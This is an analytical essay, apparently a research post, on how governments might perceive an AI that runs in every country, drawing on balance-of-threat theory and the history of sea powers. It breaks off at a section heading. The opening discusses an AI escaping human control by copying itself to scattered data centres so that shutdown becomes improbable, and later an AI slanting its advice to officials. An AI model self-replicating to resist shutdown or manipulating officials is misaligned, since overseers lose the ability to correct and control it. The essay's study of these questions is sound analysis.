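This is a reasonable description of a very large training project. The hardware is in big buildings that draw enormous power, and Epoch AI finds them using satellite images and building permits, so intelligence agencies presumably can too. But in September more than half of the world's AI computing power was outside the sites Epoch tracked. Epoch also estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, roughly a third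 of the country's total. Rivals could probably find most of the largest projects, but they might not know whether they had found all of them.

The argument fits much less well once training is over, because the developer or the AI itself can then make copies. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger. They describe how an AI that escaped human control might spread copies of itself to scattered data centres. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose attackers have a 90% chance of disabling any one site, and success at one site makes no difference to success at another. The chance of disabling all n sites is then:

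chance of disabling every site = 0.9ⁿ

If each attempt to shut down a site has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of shutting down every site is 35% with 10 sites and about 1 in 38,000 with 100. In practice the attempts would not be independent. A weakness shared by all the copies could make it much easier to stop them together, while an attack on one site might alert the operators of the others. Stopping copies in 30 countries would also be harder politically than stopping a single project with one host state, because it would require 30 governments to cooperate, or else attacks on those that refused.

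The number of usable sites depends on how much hardware each copy needs. If a copy took up most of a very large data centre, the AI could run in only a few places, most of them American, and would have little redundancy. If a copy needed only a modest number of chips, it could run in any of the 33 countries in the cloud census and probably many others. Training could also become harder to locate. Hendrycks and colleagues allow that, in the distant future, AI development may need less computing power or less centralisation.

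An AI might be hard to switch off even if all its locations are known. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that economies could come to rely on AI the way they rely on the power grid, so that shutting it down would cut off people's livelihoods, and that people would gradually lose the skills to manage without it. Attackers would then be reluctant to disable the data centres, particularly if their own hospitals and banks used them. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues tries to avoid this kind of damage by distinguishing projects that would upset the balance of power from data centres that merely run everyday AI services, which it aims to spare.

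Mutual Assured AI Malfunction therefore applies best to an AI that someone is still building. A non-territorial AI has passed that stage, since it already runs in many countries. The proposal might help prevent such an AI, but it offers much less to governments that already have one inside their borders.

### Dependence in place of distance

Distance in kilometres cannot explain why one government is more exposed than another to an AI that runs in every country. Embedding, the extent to which a country's essential services depend on the AI, might explain it, because embedding varies between countries and directly affects what the AI could do to them. No one seems to have built a measure of embedding for this purpose, so what follows is a proposal.

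The obvious starting point is the damage if the AI stopped working. For each essential service, such as electricity, payments or hospitals, this depends on how harmful an interruption would be, how much of the service needs the AI, and how long a replacement would take:

loss from withdrawal = sum over services of (harm per day without the service × share of the service that needs the AI × days to replace it)

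A country with few users could score high if its central bank could not process payments without the AI, while a country where most people use AI for homework and holiday plans could score low. The time to replace the AI would depend on whether another system was available and whether enough staff still knew how to do the work themselves. The formula is crude because it treats services as separate. A power cut also stops payments, so the true loss could be much larger than the sum.

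It also leaves out harm that an AI could do while working normally. An AI that controls a dam's gates could do great harm even if engineers could replace it within an hour. An AI that recommends interest rates can mislead officials, but one that moves money can steal it. A measure of embedding would therefore have to record what the AI is allowed to do and whether a person checks its actions before they take effect.

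Existing data cover little of this. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) cites an official count of about 1,200 uses of AI that American federal agencies reported in 2022. An inventory like that is more useful for the measure than a survey of users, but a total doesn't distinguish a tool that sorts mail from one that approves benefits.

Research on "AI sovereignty" comes closer, because it is about dependence. Researchers at Brookings (2026) advise governments to map their dependence layer by layer, from minerals and energy to chips, models and applications. Such a map shows where foreign suppliers could cut a country off. A French government commission quoted by Srivastava and Bullock shares this worry, writing that weak control of technology "effectively implies a one-way dependence on other countries". But a country can depend heavily on an AI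 without depending on foreigners. The United States has most of the chips and many of the leading developers, so it would look fairly self-reliant on such a map, even if its banks and power grid could not run for a day without the AI.

Buying hardware or services for use at home might not solve the problem. Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty offerings* finds that products from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft can give governments more control over their infrastructure and data, but often shift dependence rather than end it. If the new data centre runs another copy of the same AI, that AI is as embedded in the country as before. The country does gain the ability to switch off the copy it hosts, so a measure of embedding should be read alongside a record of who can switch the AI off.

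Unlike distance, dependence can also be unequal. A country may need an AI far more than the AI needs that country, or the reverse. An AI that ran mostly on American chips and electricity would depend on the United States, which would give Washington leverage over it that Nairobi would not have. The measure would have to include dependence in both directions.

Dependence would also be much easier to misjudge than distance. A government could come to depend on an AI within a few years, as one ministry after another adopted it, without anyone tracking how much the government relied on it overall.

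## If distance is zero for every country

Suppose a non-territorial AI runs in every country, and ignore for now how much each country depends on it. Balance-of-threat theory then seems to imply that every government should find the AI alarming:

1. Other things being equal, nearby powers are more threatening than distant ones.
2. The AI is at no distance from any country.
3. So in every country, the AI is as threatening as nearness can make it.

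This argument is easy to draw from Walt's theory, though nobody seems to have published it. An easy reply is that if the AI is equally near to everyone, its nearness can't explain why one government opposes it and another does nothing. The argument and the reply could both be right, although they sound incompatible.

### Testing the premises

Walt thinks nearby powers are more threatening because states lose strength over distance. To see whether this holds for an AI, suppose one runs only in Chile and can disrupt Norway's power grid over the internet. Its developer then installs copies in Oslo. If the AI was losing no strength over the distance from Chile, the copies in Oslo add nothing to what it can do to the grid.

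An AI like this would not be more threatening for being nearer, at least in terms of reach. The conclusion would still hold, though, because Norway and every other country were already as exposed to the AI in Chile as they would be to one next door. Copies inside a country would matter more if they let the AI get around barriers such as blocks on foreign traffic.

Walt's claim also holds only when other things are equal, which is rare. Finland bordered the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War but stayed out of NATO, then applied to join in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), an interview in Fletcher Security Review, Walt attributed Finland's and Sweden's decisions to join NATO to Russia's apparent willingness to take risks, and said that Russia was not more powerful than the Soviet Union had been. He thought his theory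 was holding up reasonably well, but said he was probably not its most objective judge.

Finland was no closer to Russia in 2022 than in 1962, so proximity can't explain the timing of its NATO application. It may help explain which neutral countries applied, since Ireland and Austria, which are farther from Russia, did not. A powerful force nearby can also be reassuring. Walt noted in a 2002 chapter that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan regard American troops in Asia as stabilizing and non-threatening, because they worry more about other states in the region and about each other.

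Countries that share a border are zero kilometres apart at their nearest points. If nearness works the same way for an AI at zero distance from every country, its proximity alone would make it seem no more threatening than a bordering state, and most bordering states are at peace most of the time.

An AI that runs a country's hospitals and banks is arguably nearer than a neighbour. But distance can't be less than zero, so research on neighbours can't be used to estimate how much more threatening such an AI would be. The AI also wouldn't be equally near to every country in every sense, because some countries would depend on it more than others, and officials might not notice it where it did very little. The assumption that distance is zero for every country is most plausible when distance refers to reach, meaning the AI's ability to act in a country.

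Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion covers only one of Walt's four factors. The AI could be as near as possible to every country and still not frighten governments that thought it was weak or friendly.

### Threat level and threat ranking

Forecasters have also found that a constant can't explain a difference. *IP Equations*, from the University of Denver's Pardee Center, describes how International Futures, a computer model of long-term global trends, estimates the chance of military conflict between each pair of countries. The Center thinks physical proximity may well be the best single predictor of past conflicts. But two countries that share a border this year will almost certainly share it next year, so the border is nearly useless for forecasting whether the risk between them will rise or fall. Forecasters have to rely on things that change, such as the balance of power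 or a country's commitment to democracy.

An AI's nearness would change as the AI spread, but once the AI was everywhere, its nearness would be the same for every country. The AI's spread could therefore help explain why governments in general had become more worried, but not why Brazil was more worried than Japan. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen, but because every house contains oxygen, it can't explain why one house burned down and the one next door did not.

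The argument from ubiquity is that the AI's threat level would be higher everywhere than if the same AI were kept at a distance. The reply is about why governments react differently, which in Walt's theory depends largely on how each government ranks the threats it faces. According to a footnote in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the theory's predictions rest on the distribution of threats, not on how threatening any one state is in absolute terms.

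An AI could therefore threaten two countries equally, yet be the greatest threat to one and only the third greatest to the other, because their other threats differ. The nearness of their neighbours would still help explain why the two governments reacted differently to the AI.

### Three countries and a hostile state

A small example shows how this works. The numbers and the formula are invented for illustration and come from no study. Suppose a hostile state scores 60 for its power, offensive capability and intentions together, and the AI scores 40. To take account of proximity, we multiply each score by a nearness between 0 and 1, where 1 is as near as possible:

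threat level = combined score for the other factors × nearness

Multiplying has a precedent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a common saying among defence analysts, that threat equals capability times intent, to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament. Singer's version defined perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent, so the perceived threat would disappear if either fell to zero.

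Country A borders the hostile state, B is farther away and C is farther still, so the state's nearness to them is 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The table compares the state with three versions of the AI. The first is equally near to every country. The second has a nearness equal to each country's embedding, which is 0.9 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in C. The third is "nowhere" and has a nearness of 0.

| Country | Hostile state | AI everywhere | AI with unequal embedding | AI "nowhere" |
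|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 40 × 0 = 0 |
| B | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 40 × 0 = 0 |
| C | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 40 × 0 = 0 |

If the AI is everywhere, its threat level is 40 in all three countries. B and C rank it first, but A does not, because the hostile state is next door to A. A country ranks the AI first if the hostile state's nearness to that country is less than 40/60, or about 0.67.

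Being everywhere can change a threat's rank as well as its level. A distant power with the same score as the AI and a nearness of 0.2 to every country would have a threat level of 8, and would not come first even in C. Raising its nearness to 1 adds 32 points in each country, which puts it first in two of them. The reply to the argument from ubiquity is right that the AI's nearness can't explain why A and B differ, but without that nearness they would not differ, because all three countries would put the hostile state first.

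Suppose the AI gradually becomes more capable, so that its score rises from zero. It overtakes the hostile state in C when its score passes 12, in B when it passes 30, and in A only when it passes 60. Countries with dangerous neighbours would therefore be the last to treat the AI as their main threat, even if it was equally present in every country. South Korea, for example, might still be preoccupied with North Korea long after New Zealand, which has no hostile neighbour, had put the AI first. The two governments could still agree about how dangerous the AI was, so South Korea's priorities would not be evidence that it was complacent about AI.

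With unequal embedding, the AI's threat levels fall to 36, 24 and 8, and the hostile state now comes first in all three countries. This is because the country that depends most on the AI also has the most dangerous neighbour. If A and C swapped their embedding, the AI would have a threat level of 36 in C, against 12 for the hostile state, and would come first there. It is hard to say which pattern is more realistic, but a country with a dangerous neighbour has a reason to adopt AI quickly for defence, which would tend to make high embedding and high danger occur together.

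Embedding also changes the order in which countries start to rank the AI first. With the values in the table, a more capable AI would overtake the hostile state in B when its score passed 50, in C at 60 and in A at about 67. C has the least to fear from the hostile state, but it depends so little on the AI that B would rank the AI first before C did.

The strangest result is in the "nowhere" column, where an AI with a nearness of 0 has a threat level of 0 in every country, even if its score rises from 40 to 4,000. That can't be right for an AI that can shut down a power grid.

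### Adding instead of multiplying

The AI no longer vanishes if we add points for nearness instead. The Pardee Center does something like this in International Futures. The model starts from a base level of threat for each pair of countries, which can reflect contiguity and territorial disputes, and then adds terms for changes in power and in other things, such as democracy. In the three-country example, suppose nearness is worth up to 30 points:

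threat level = combined score for the other factors + (30 × nearness)

| Country | Hostile state | AI everywhere | AI "nowhere" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 + 30 = 90 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| B | 60 + 15 = 75 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| C | 60 + 6 = 66 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 0 = 40 |

An AI without territory now has a threat level of 40 in every country. It gets no points for nearness but keeps its points for power, offensive capability and intentions. It still doesn't rank first in any of the three countries, but a more capable AI could. With a score of 80, it would outrank the hostile state in B and C.

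When the AI is everywhere, only C now ranks it first. B would too if nearness were worth more than 40 points. A would not at any value, because nearness would add the same number of points to the AI and the hostile state, and the state starts with the higher score. The prediction that countries with dangerous neighbours would be the last to rank an equally present AI first therefore holds whether we add or multiply.

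Neither method works well for both neighbours and distant powers. Adding implies that Luxembourg's nearness worries Belgium as much as Russia's nearness worries Estonia, since both pairs share a border and would get the full 30 points. Multiplying avoids this, because a harmless neighbour has a low score to multiply. It also fits better with Reed and Chiba's finding that states respond much more strongly to the balance of forces when the other state is a neighbour. But multiplying by zero makes even the strongest distant power harmless, which is wrong because intercontinental missiles exist.

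Much of the trouble with describing an AI's location as "nowhere" comes from confusing having no location with being extremely far away. A nearness of 0 suits a power that can't affect a country at all, as the Aztec Empire couldn't affect China in 1450. An AI without a homeland can affect a country, so it would make more sense to leave nearness out when calculating its perceived threat.

If we multiply by nearness, the AI gets a threat level of 40 whether we leave nearness out or treat the AI as being everywhere. This makes sense if a nearness below 1 represents strength lost over distance, because an AI that loses none keeps its full score. If we add nearness instead, leaving it out still gives 40, but an AI that is everywhere gets 70. So whether an AI is everywhere or nowhere matters only if nearness is alarming in itself, and not just because it lets a power use its strength. If humans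 have an instinct to defend their own ground, that would be a reason to think it is.

### Neighbours and hegemons

The example treats one hostile state and one AI as the same kind of threat. Frendem (2016), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that great powers face two different kinds of threat at once, and that theories like Walt's wrongly assume that states respond to only one important threat.

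One threat comes from a potential hegemon, the strongest state on a continent, which might eventually be able to defeat all the others combined. A hegemon could impose its will on everyone, so Frendem writes that the danger of one "concerns every state equally". The other threat comes from neighbours, which may seize a state's territory or influence without endangering anyone except that state and perhaps its allies. Losses to neighbours are much more common than the rise of a hegemon and can be just as serious. Austria, Prussia and Russia, none of which dominated Europe, took all of Poland's territory between 1772 and 1795.

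How a state responds to the potential hegemon depends partly on its neighbours. If it balances, it uses up resources it may need against them and gives them a chance to ally with the hegemon. If it bandwagons, it may gain protection against its neighbours, but hegemony becomes more likely. Frendem argues that great powers weigh these risks against each other, and that this explains weak opposition to potential hegemons better than domestic politics does. The thesis tests the theory on European great powers between 1683 and 1913 and finds that it predicts their behaviour well.

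By this reasoning, Country A might not only rank the AI below the hostile state as a threat, but also side with the AI if the AI could protect it. *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 2002) describes something similar in Napoleon's time. By 1811 France dominated most of Europe, and Russia, one of the few powers still able to resist, was collaborating with France against Britain. Britain opposed Russia's designs on the Ottoman Empire. The successful coalition against France formed only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and, more importantly, after events in Russia and Spain had shown that France was weaker than people thought.

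Wohlforth concludes that states usually care more about their own neighbourhoods than about the global balance of power. He adds that local quarrels distract states less in a compact region like Europe, where the strongest power is close to everyone, than in a world where that power is an ocean away. An AI inside every country would be a local problem everywhere. That should make governments more willing to oppose it than they would be to oppose an equally strong power overseas, although they would still have their neighbours to worry about.

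A non-territorial AI doesn't clearly fit either of Frendem's categories. It could concern every state, as a hegemon does, but it could also resemble a neighbour. Frendem defines neighbours as great powers that can project considerable power onto each other, whether or not they share a border. Russia was Prussia's neighbour in this sense during the Seven Years' War, although Poland lay between them. Between 1803 and 1805, the English Channel and the Royal Navy kept Napoleon's 200,000 men at Boulogne, so he was not Britain's neighbour. If we extend the definition to an AI that can act with considerable force in every country, it would be everyone's neighbour.

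The AI would threaten every country as a neighbour, because it could reach them all, and as a potential hegemon, because it might end up ruling them all. Its location would hardly matter to the second threat. A weak AI might be a neighbour without being a plausible hegemon, and governments tend to discount dangers that are far in the future. Frendem doubts that the other great powers in 1740 worried much about Prussia making a bid for hegemony, which it did 174 years later as part of Germany. They had little reason to worry, but an AI might become powerful much faster than Prussia did.

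Even governments that rank the AI as their top threat may hesitate to act, because of how their neighbours would respond. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, argue that China, Russia, Japan and Germany could not build up their forces against the United States without immediately threatening their neighbours. If B responded to the AI by expanding its cyber forces or training a rival AI, A and C might worry more about B. Each country would also be tempted to wait for another to stop the AI, since all of them would benefit. Walt (2000), in an earlier version of *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, used this collective-goods problem, together with balance-of-threat theory, to explain why states did so little to oppose the United States.

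Frendem's evidence covers European great powers and stops in 1913, so it is only suggestive for AI. The theory also assumes that governments have good information about each other's capabilities. Frendem defends this assumption by pointing out that the size of a population or an economy is hard to hide and that tanks and aircraft carriers are easy to detect. An AI's strength would lie largely in its skills and its access to other people's computer systems, which are much harder to observe. A government could count the tanks across its border but have only a vague idea of what the AI inside its banks could do, which would give it another reason to focus on its neighbor.

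## Worldwide powers that provoked few opposing alliances

Several states could send ships almost anywhere in the world but showed little interest in taking land from other great powers. Other governments seldom united against them, which suggests that reach alone does not frighten governments. This is probably the best historical reason to think that an AI present in every country might not alarm governments much.

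### Camarina's choice

The argument that an overseas power is less frightening than a neighbour is more than 2,400 years old. In 415 BC Athens sent a fleet to Sicily, where its main opponent was the powerful city of Syracuse. Both sides sent envoys to Camarina, a town on the island's southern coast. The historian Thucydides gives their speeches, which reflect his own view of how each side probably reasoned.

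An essay in The American Interest retells the debate. Hermocrates, speaking for Syracuse, warned Camarina that if it sided with Athens, it would either become part of the prize in an Athenian victory or face punishment and lasting hostility from a victorious Syracuse. Euphemus, the Athenian envoy, replied that Camarina had little to fear from Athens, which could not hold Sicily even if it wanted to because the voyage was too long and large cities were too hard to garrison. Syracuse, he said, was always close by and had more people than the whole Athenian expedition.

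Thucydides writes that the Camarinaeans had always been on bad terms with Syracuse and preferred the Athenians, though they worried that Athens might conquer Sicily. They feared Syracuse more because it was their neighbour, and they thought it might win even without their help. So they avoided openly choosing a side and gave Syracuse as little help as they could. Two years later, they sent it a substantial force.

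Euphemus was right that Camarina feared Syracuse more than Athens, but he was wrong about what Camarina would do. Walt thought distance made the United States an attractive ally because a distant power seems less threatening. For Camarina, distance also made Athens a less reliable protector, since the Athenians would eventually go home and Syracuse would still be there. The essay uses the story to argue that the United States should keep large land forces near its allies. The case of one small city isn't enough to settle that question, and the war was already turning against Athens when Camarina sent its main force to help Syracuse, so it may have been joining the winning side.

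### Five centuries of alliances

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, looked for a general pattern in the alliances of the last five centuries. They compared Europe, where the leading power was the state strongest on land, with the global maritime system, where it was the state with the strongest navy and usually the richest economy. They examined how often other great powers allied against the leader, how large these coalitions were, and whether both changed as power became more concentrated.

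Great powers often allied against the leading state in Europe, but much less often against the leading state in the global system. When one state held a larger share of naval power, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it, while alliances with it were more common and larger. We would expect the reverse if states simply opposed the strongest.

*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, an earlier conference paper by Levy and Thompson (2007), reported that great powers in Europe had systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against a state just because it had the strongest army. It also reported that sea powers that came comparably close to dominating the global system did not provoke the same reaction.

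One exception was the American War of Independence, when France and Spain both fought Britain, which had the world's strongest navy, and the Dutch Republic was soon at war with it too. France wanted to reverse its losses in an earlier war. Spain wanted to recover Gibraltar and Minorca, which Britain had seized early in the century, so Britain faced this coalition partly because it held land that another great power had lost.

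Levy and Thompson's explanation, quoted at length in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), starts from the premise that states most want to protect their territory and their "constitutional integrity", meaning their ability to keep their own system of government. A large invading army endangers both, because it can occupy land, remove leaders and impose new institutions. Sea powers have smaller armies, so they are less able to do this to another great power. They also have less reason to, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade.

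Other countries may resent a sea power's control of markets or its trading terms, but Levy and Thompson think this resentment is minor compared with the fear of invasion. They quote Norman Angell, a British writer who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism". He answered that only militarism encroached on "social and political freedom".

The same explanation covers why great powers often allied with the leading sea power. It could help them against a land power or another rival, it gave them access to a profitable trading system, and it might share the spoils of a war it was likely to win. Sea powers posed a greater threat to one another because they competed for the same trade and for control of the oceans.

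Trade may have become an even better route to power since then. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay on continental and maritime powers, argues that it became far easier to gain power through industry and commerce than through wars that destroy wealth. About 90% of traded goods by weight now arrive by sea, and undersea cables carry 99% of international communications. A state that benefits from this system has a reason to tolerate the power that keeps it running.

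The pattern describes relations among great powers, but weaker societies experienced sea powers very differently. The East India Company came to India to trade, and by 1765 it was collecting Bengal's taxes. Levy and Thompson allow for this by limiting their claim about sovereignty to other leading powers in more developed areas. But wanting markets did not stop a sea power from taking over a country that was too weak to prevent it.

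### Navies, islands and marines

In a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson, the political scientist David Blagden argued that their explanation might mistake an effect of geography for an effect of naval power. Britain is surrounded by sea and the United States has an ocean on either side, so other great powers may have felt safe from both countries because of the water, whatever kind of forces the two countries had.

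John Mearsheimer, another American political scientist, had made a similar argument about "the stopping power of water". *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2020) contrasts the two views. Levy and Thompson think other states tolerate sea powers because they threaten few core interests and provide useful services, such as keeping trade routes open. Mearsheimer thinks great powers on opposite sides of the water fear each other less because landing an army on a defended coast is so difficult. Both views predict few coalitions against Britain or the United States, so we can't determine which is right from the two longest-lasting examples.

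The Dutch Republic is more informative, because it was the leading sea power of the seventeenth century and had land borders. France and England attacked it together in 1672. This seems to support Blagden, but the attackers were not necessarily afraid of the Dutch, who were rich and had left their land defences weak. By 1674 England had made peace, and Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor were fighting on the Dutch side against France, the strongest land power in Europe. This realignment fits Levy and Thompson's explanation well.

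Blagden also objected that some naval forces do threaten territory. A fleet can land marines and carry an army's supplies. Julian Corbett, a British naval strategist whom Gartzke and Lindsay quote, thought that great wars were nearly always decided by what an army could do, or by fear of "what the fleet makes it possible for your army to do". In *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power*, a Heritage Foundation report, Eaglen and McGrath (2011) note that 90% of the material for the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan arrived by sea. Those wars began with the overthrow of two governments, so American sea power has helped overturn the domestic order in some countries.

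This weakens the idea that navies are harmless by nature, but Levy and Thompson's claim requires only that sea powers be less able and less inclined than land powers to invade other great powers. Iraq and Afghanistan were much weaker than the United States, and invading Russia or China from the sea would be harder.

Blagden's remaining objection was that counting only alliances misses states that balance by building up their own forces. Germany, for example, built a large battle fleet against Britain before the First World War. Levy and Thompson themselves write that great powers respond to land powers with alliances, arms or both.

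Missing some rearmament would matter mainly if states tended to form alliances against land powers but build their own weapons against sea powers. They may have done this because an ally with a large army is a great help against an invader but of little use against a distant fleet, so a state that fears a navy may have to build ships itself. If so, Levy and Thompson's results overstate how relaxed other states were about sea powers.

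*Sea Power is Benign Power* (Blagden, 2014) recommended that Britain return to a less aggressive strategy focused on the sea, and argued that international relations theory supported this. Blagden did not reject the view that sea powers are less alarming, and disagreed with Levy and Thompson mostly about why other states tolerate them. The reason matters here because an AI could share a sea power's lack of interest in land without having any water around it.

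A power that provokes few opposing alliances can still start many disputes. Gartzke and Lindsay found that countries with unusually large navies for their military budgets received more diplomatic recognition and fought farther from home, but were also more likely to start military disputes. They suggest that this is because ships are mobile and sometimes hard to detect. A navy lets leaders intervene in places they care about only a little. It is also a less clear commitment than an army stationed on a border, because other governments can't easily tell where it will go next or how long it will stay.

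### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became the only superpower. Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that other great powers would soon rise and balance against it. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne (2006) admits that "these predictions were wrong". He gives three reasons: other major powers had incentives to align with the United States as well as to oppose it; Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems; and it is harder to balance against a state that is already dominant than against one that is still rising.

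Scholars who favour American dominance, known as primacists, offered more reassuring explanations. Some argued that other countries couldn't balance against the United States because it was so far ahead that opposing it would do them too much harm. Others argued that these countries had no need to, because American forces did not threaten them, they benefited from American leadership, and they trusted the intentions of a liberal democracy.

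These explanations are compatible, but only the second implies that other governments felt safe, since a frightened government may also do nothing if it thinks resistance is futile. In Eaglen and McGrath's view, countries that stopped investing in their navies were either confident in American protection or convinced that a challenge would be futile.

Levy and Thompson argue that the puzzle arose only because scholars applied a rule about European land powers to a global sea power. Eaglen and McGrath quote their conclusion that the decision of many strong states to ally with the United States, during and after the Cold War, is consistent with how states have behaved in the global system for five centuries. The theory has the advantage of explaining Britain's experience as well as America's. But the United States after 1991 was also far stronger than its rivals, already had many allies and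 faced no opponent able to lead a coalition, so the American case fits several theories about equally well.

The argument also depends on what counts as balancing. Primacists had in mind arms and alliances meant to stop a state from conquering others. Layne discusses three milder forms:

- Soft balancing uses diplomacy, international institutions and law to restrain the dominant state.
- In economic prebalancing, a country first closes the economic and technological gap and leaves a military build-up for later. Layne thought China was doing this in 2006.
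- Leash-slipping means building up military power in order to have an independent foreign policy. A state that does this isn't afraid that the dominant power will attack it.

By this broader definition, the United States faced more opposition than a count of alliances would show. Critics could reply that it is too broad, since almost any disagreement with Washington, or any effort to get richer, could count as balancing. Leash-slipping is the most useful of the three for thinking about threat, because it shows that a government can work to reduce another's power over it without expecting an invasion.

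The dispute continues. According to a 2024 explainer from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours restraint, supporters of American primacy believe it can be stable, while critics expect it to overextend the country and provoke other powers to balance against it. A lasting coalition against the United States would count against Levy and Thompson's theory, unless it formed in response to American land forces rather than sea power.

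### Would governments treat an AI as a sea power?

Levy and Thompson warned in 2007 that the arrangements they had studied in Europe and the global system were "probably not generalizable to other systems". They were writing about states, so applying their explanation to an AI without territory is a rather speculative inference. It is still worth trying because each explanation for why sea powers met so little opposition depends on a particular feature of those powers, and an AI would have only some of these features.

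| Why few great powers opposed the leading sea power | Would this apply to a non-territorial AI? | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted markets more than their land | It may want no land, but could want control of other things | Little fear of losing territory |
| It could not easily overthrow their governments | Not if the AI can control or disable the systems they govern with | Strong fear if it seems willing to do so |
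| Water made invasion difficult | No | No protection |
| It offered trade and help against rivals | Yes, if the AI is useful and cooperative | Some states side with it |
| Opposition seemed hopeless | Possibly, if the AI is powerful enough | Little opposition, however afraid they are |

The first two rows usually went together for sea powers. Britain had little wish to annex France's provinces and little ability to replace its government without help from other states' armies, so the record can't easily show whether the lack of motive or the lack of means reassured France. An AI could lack only the motive. It might have no use for a province but still be able to stop a government from paying its soldiers, collecting taxes or communicating with its own ministries.

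Levy and Thompson argue that states fear armies because armies can take away their territory or their system of government, the two things states most want to protect. Their reasoning suggests that states would also be alarmed by an AI that could take away their system of government without taking their territory. The explanation therefore depends on whether a power threatens domestic political order, and seeking no land reassures other governments only as long as taking land is the main way to threaten that order.

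Japan's experience in the nineteenth century supports this reading. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853, the United States wanted trade and supplies for its ships, and had no plan to annex Japan. But the Japanese government could not keep the ships out and had to sign a treaty it did not want. Many Japanese concluded that their political order was in danger. The government began building a modern navy, and the regime that replaced it in 1868 created a conscript army. None of this would appear in a count of great-power alliances, partly because Japan was not yet a great power and partly because it armed itself instead of finding allies. A foreign power that mainly wanted markets had badly frightened Japan, although Japan also had other reasons to modernise, including internal rivalries.

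Governments facing a very capable AI might be in a position more like Japan's than France's. Sea powers seemed tolerable to other great powers partly because their own armies could defeat a landing. If an AI could overcome any government's defences, even the United States and China would be weak by comparison, and the reassuring part of the historical record would not apply to them.

A less capable AI, or one that people could easily keep out of essential systems, would fit the comparison with sea powers better. Suppose it dominated finance and software and made a great deal of money, but officials were confident it could not interfere with how they governed. Levy and Thompson's explanation then predicts resentment and complaints about unfair terms, but few coalitions against it. Many governments would want to work with it, and those with dangerous neighbours might want its help most. The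 strongest opposition might come from its competitors for markets and computing power, just as sea powers threatened each other more than they threatened land powers.

Mearsheimer's explanation is less favourable to the AI in both cases. If water kept great powers from fearing each other, governments should fear a strong AI about as much as they would fear a strong army with a clear road to the capital, because nothing comparable separates a country from software already running in its banks. Barriers such as disconnected networks could offer similar protection, but only for systems that a country managed to keep separate.

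Officials might also disagree about which kind of power they were dealing with. They can tell troopships from merchant ships, but an AI that manages a country's payments could start blocking them without any visible change in the AI. Gartzke and Lindsay found that the mobility of navies makes a state's commitments hard to read, and an AI that could move its effort between countries in seconds would be much harder to read. Some governments would judge the AI by its past behavior and others by its capabilities, so they could react to it very differently.

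An AI would also differ from a sea power in that it would not have to leave. Euphemus told Camarina that Athens could not stay in Sicily, to make Athens seem less frightening. An AI already running in a country could stay indefinitely, as Syracuse could. A government that expected the AI to survive any attempt to remove it would have to consider Hermocrates's argument that a power it failed to defeat would stay hostile for a long time. The government might cooperate with the AI because it was very afraid of it.

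## A power already inside the country

An AI that runs a country's payments and hospitals resembles a dangerous neighbour in some ways, but it also resembles a political party, foreign adviser or supplier that a government deals with at home. Walt's theory predicts that a government will oppose a neighbour it finds threatening, but research on foreign influence and on leaders with domestic enemies suggests that a government may side with a power already inside the country.

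### Penetration

Walt treats foreign influence inside a country as a possible cause of alliances, separate from threat. One state might cultivate another's officials, send it military advisers, pay for lobbying or spread propaganda there. According to the penetration hypothesis, the more access a state gains to another's political system in these ways, the more likely the two are to ally. Penetration should therefore have the opposite effect to proximity.

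Some alliances seem to fit this pattern. In 1913 a German general arrived in Constantinople to help reorganise the Ottoman army, and the next year the Ottoman Empire entered the First World War on Germany's side. But the Ottomans also feared Russia, Germany's enemy, so they would have had good reason to side with Germany even if no German officers had been in their capital.

In *The origins of alliances*, Walt studied Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and concluded that penetration was a relatively unimportant cause of alignment compared with threat. Penetration worked best in open societies, when the foreign power's aims were modest and the two countries already had other reasons to cooperate. More intrusive attempts could backfire when the target discovered them. In Sudan in 1971, for example, Communist officers briefly overthrew President Nimeiri, who then regained power,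 executed the Communist Party's leaders and turned away from Moscow.

The finding has a weakness that matters for AI, because successful penetration might change which powers a government sees as threatening. If foreign advisers persuade a government that their country is harmless, a historian will later find that the government felt no threat and may conclude that penetration made no difference.

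An AI that drafts policy papers for ministers would have extensive access to their political system. The ministers would have invited it in, so only its aims could be secret. If Walt's result carries over, access alone would not win the AI much loyalty from a government that already thought it dangerous, and evidence that it had been slanting its advice could turn a friendly government against it. But his result comes from cases of human agents, who each influence a few people. Nobody knows whether his result would hold for a system that advises most of a country's officials every day and could shape what they consider dangerous.

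### Leaders with enemies at home

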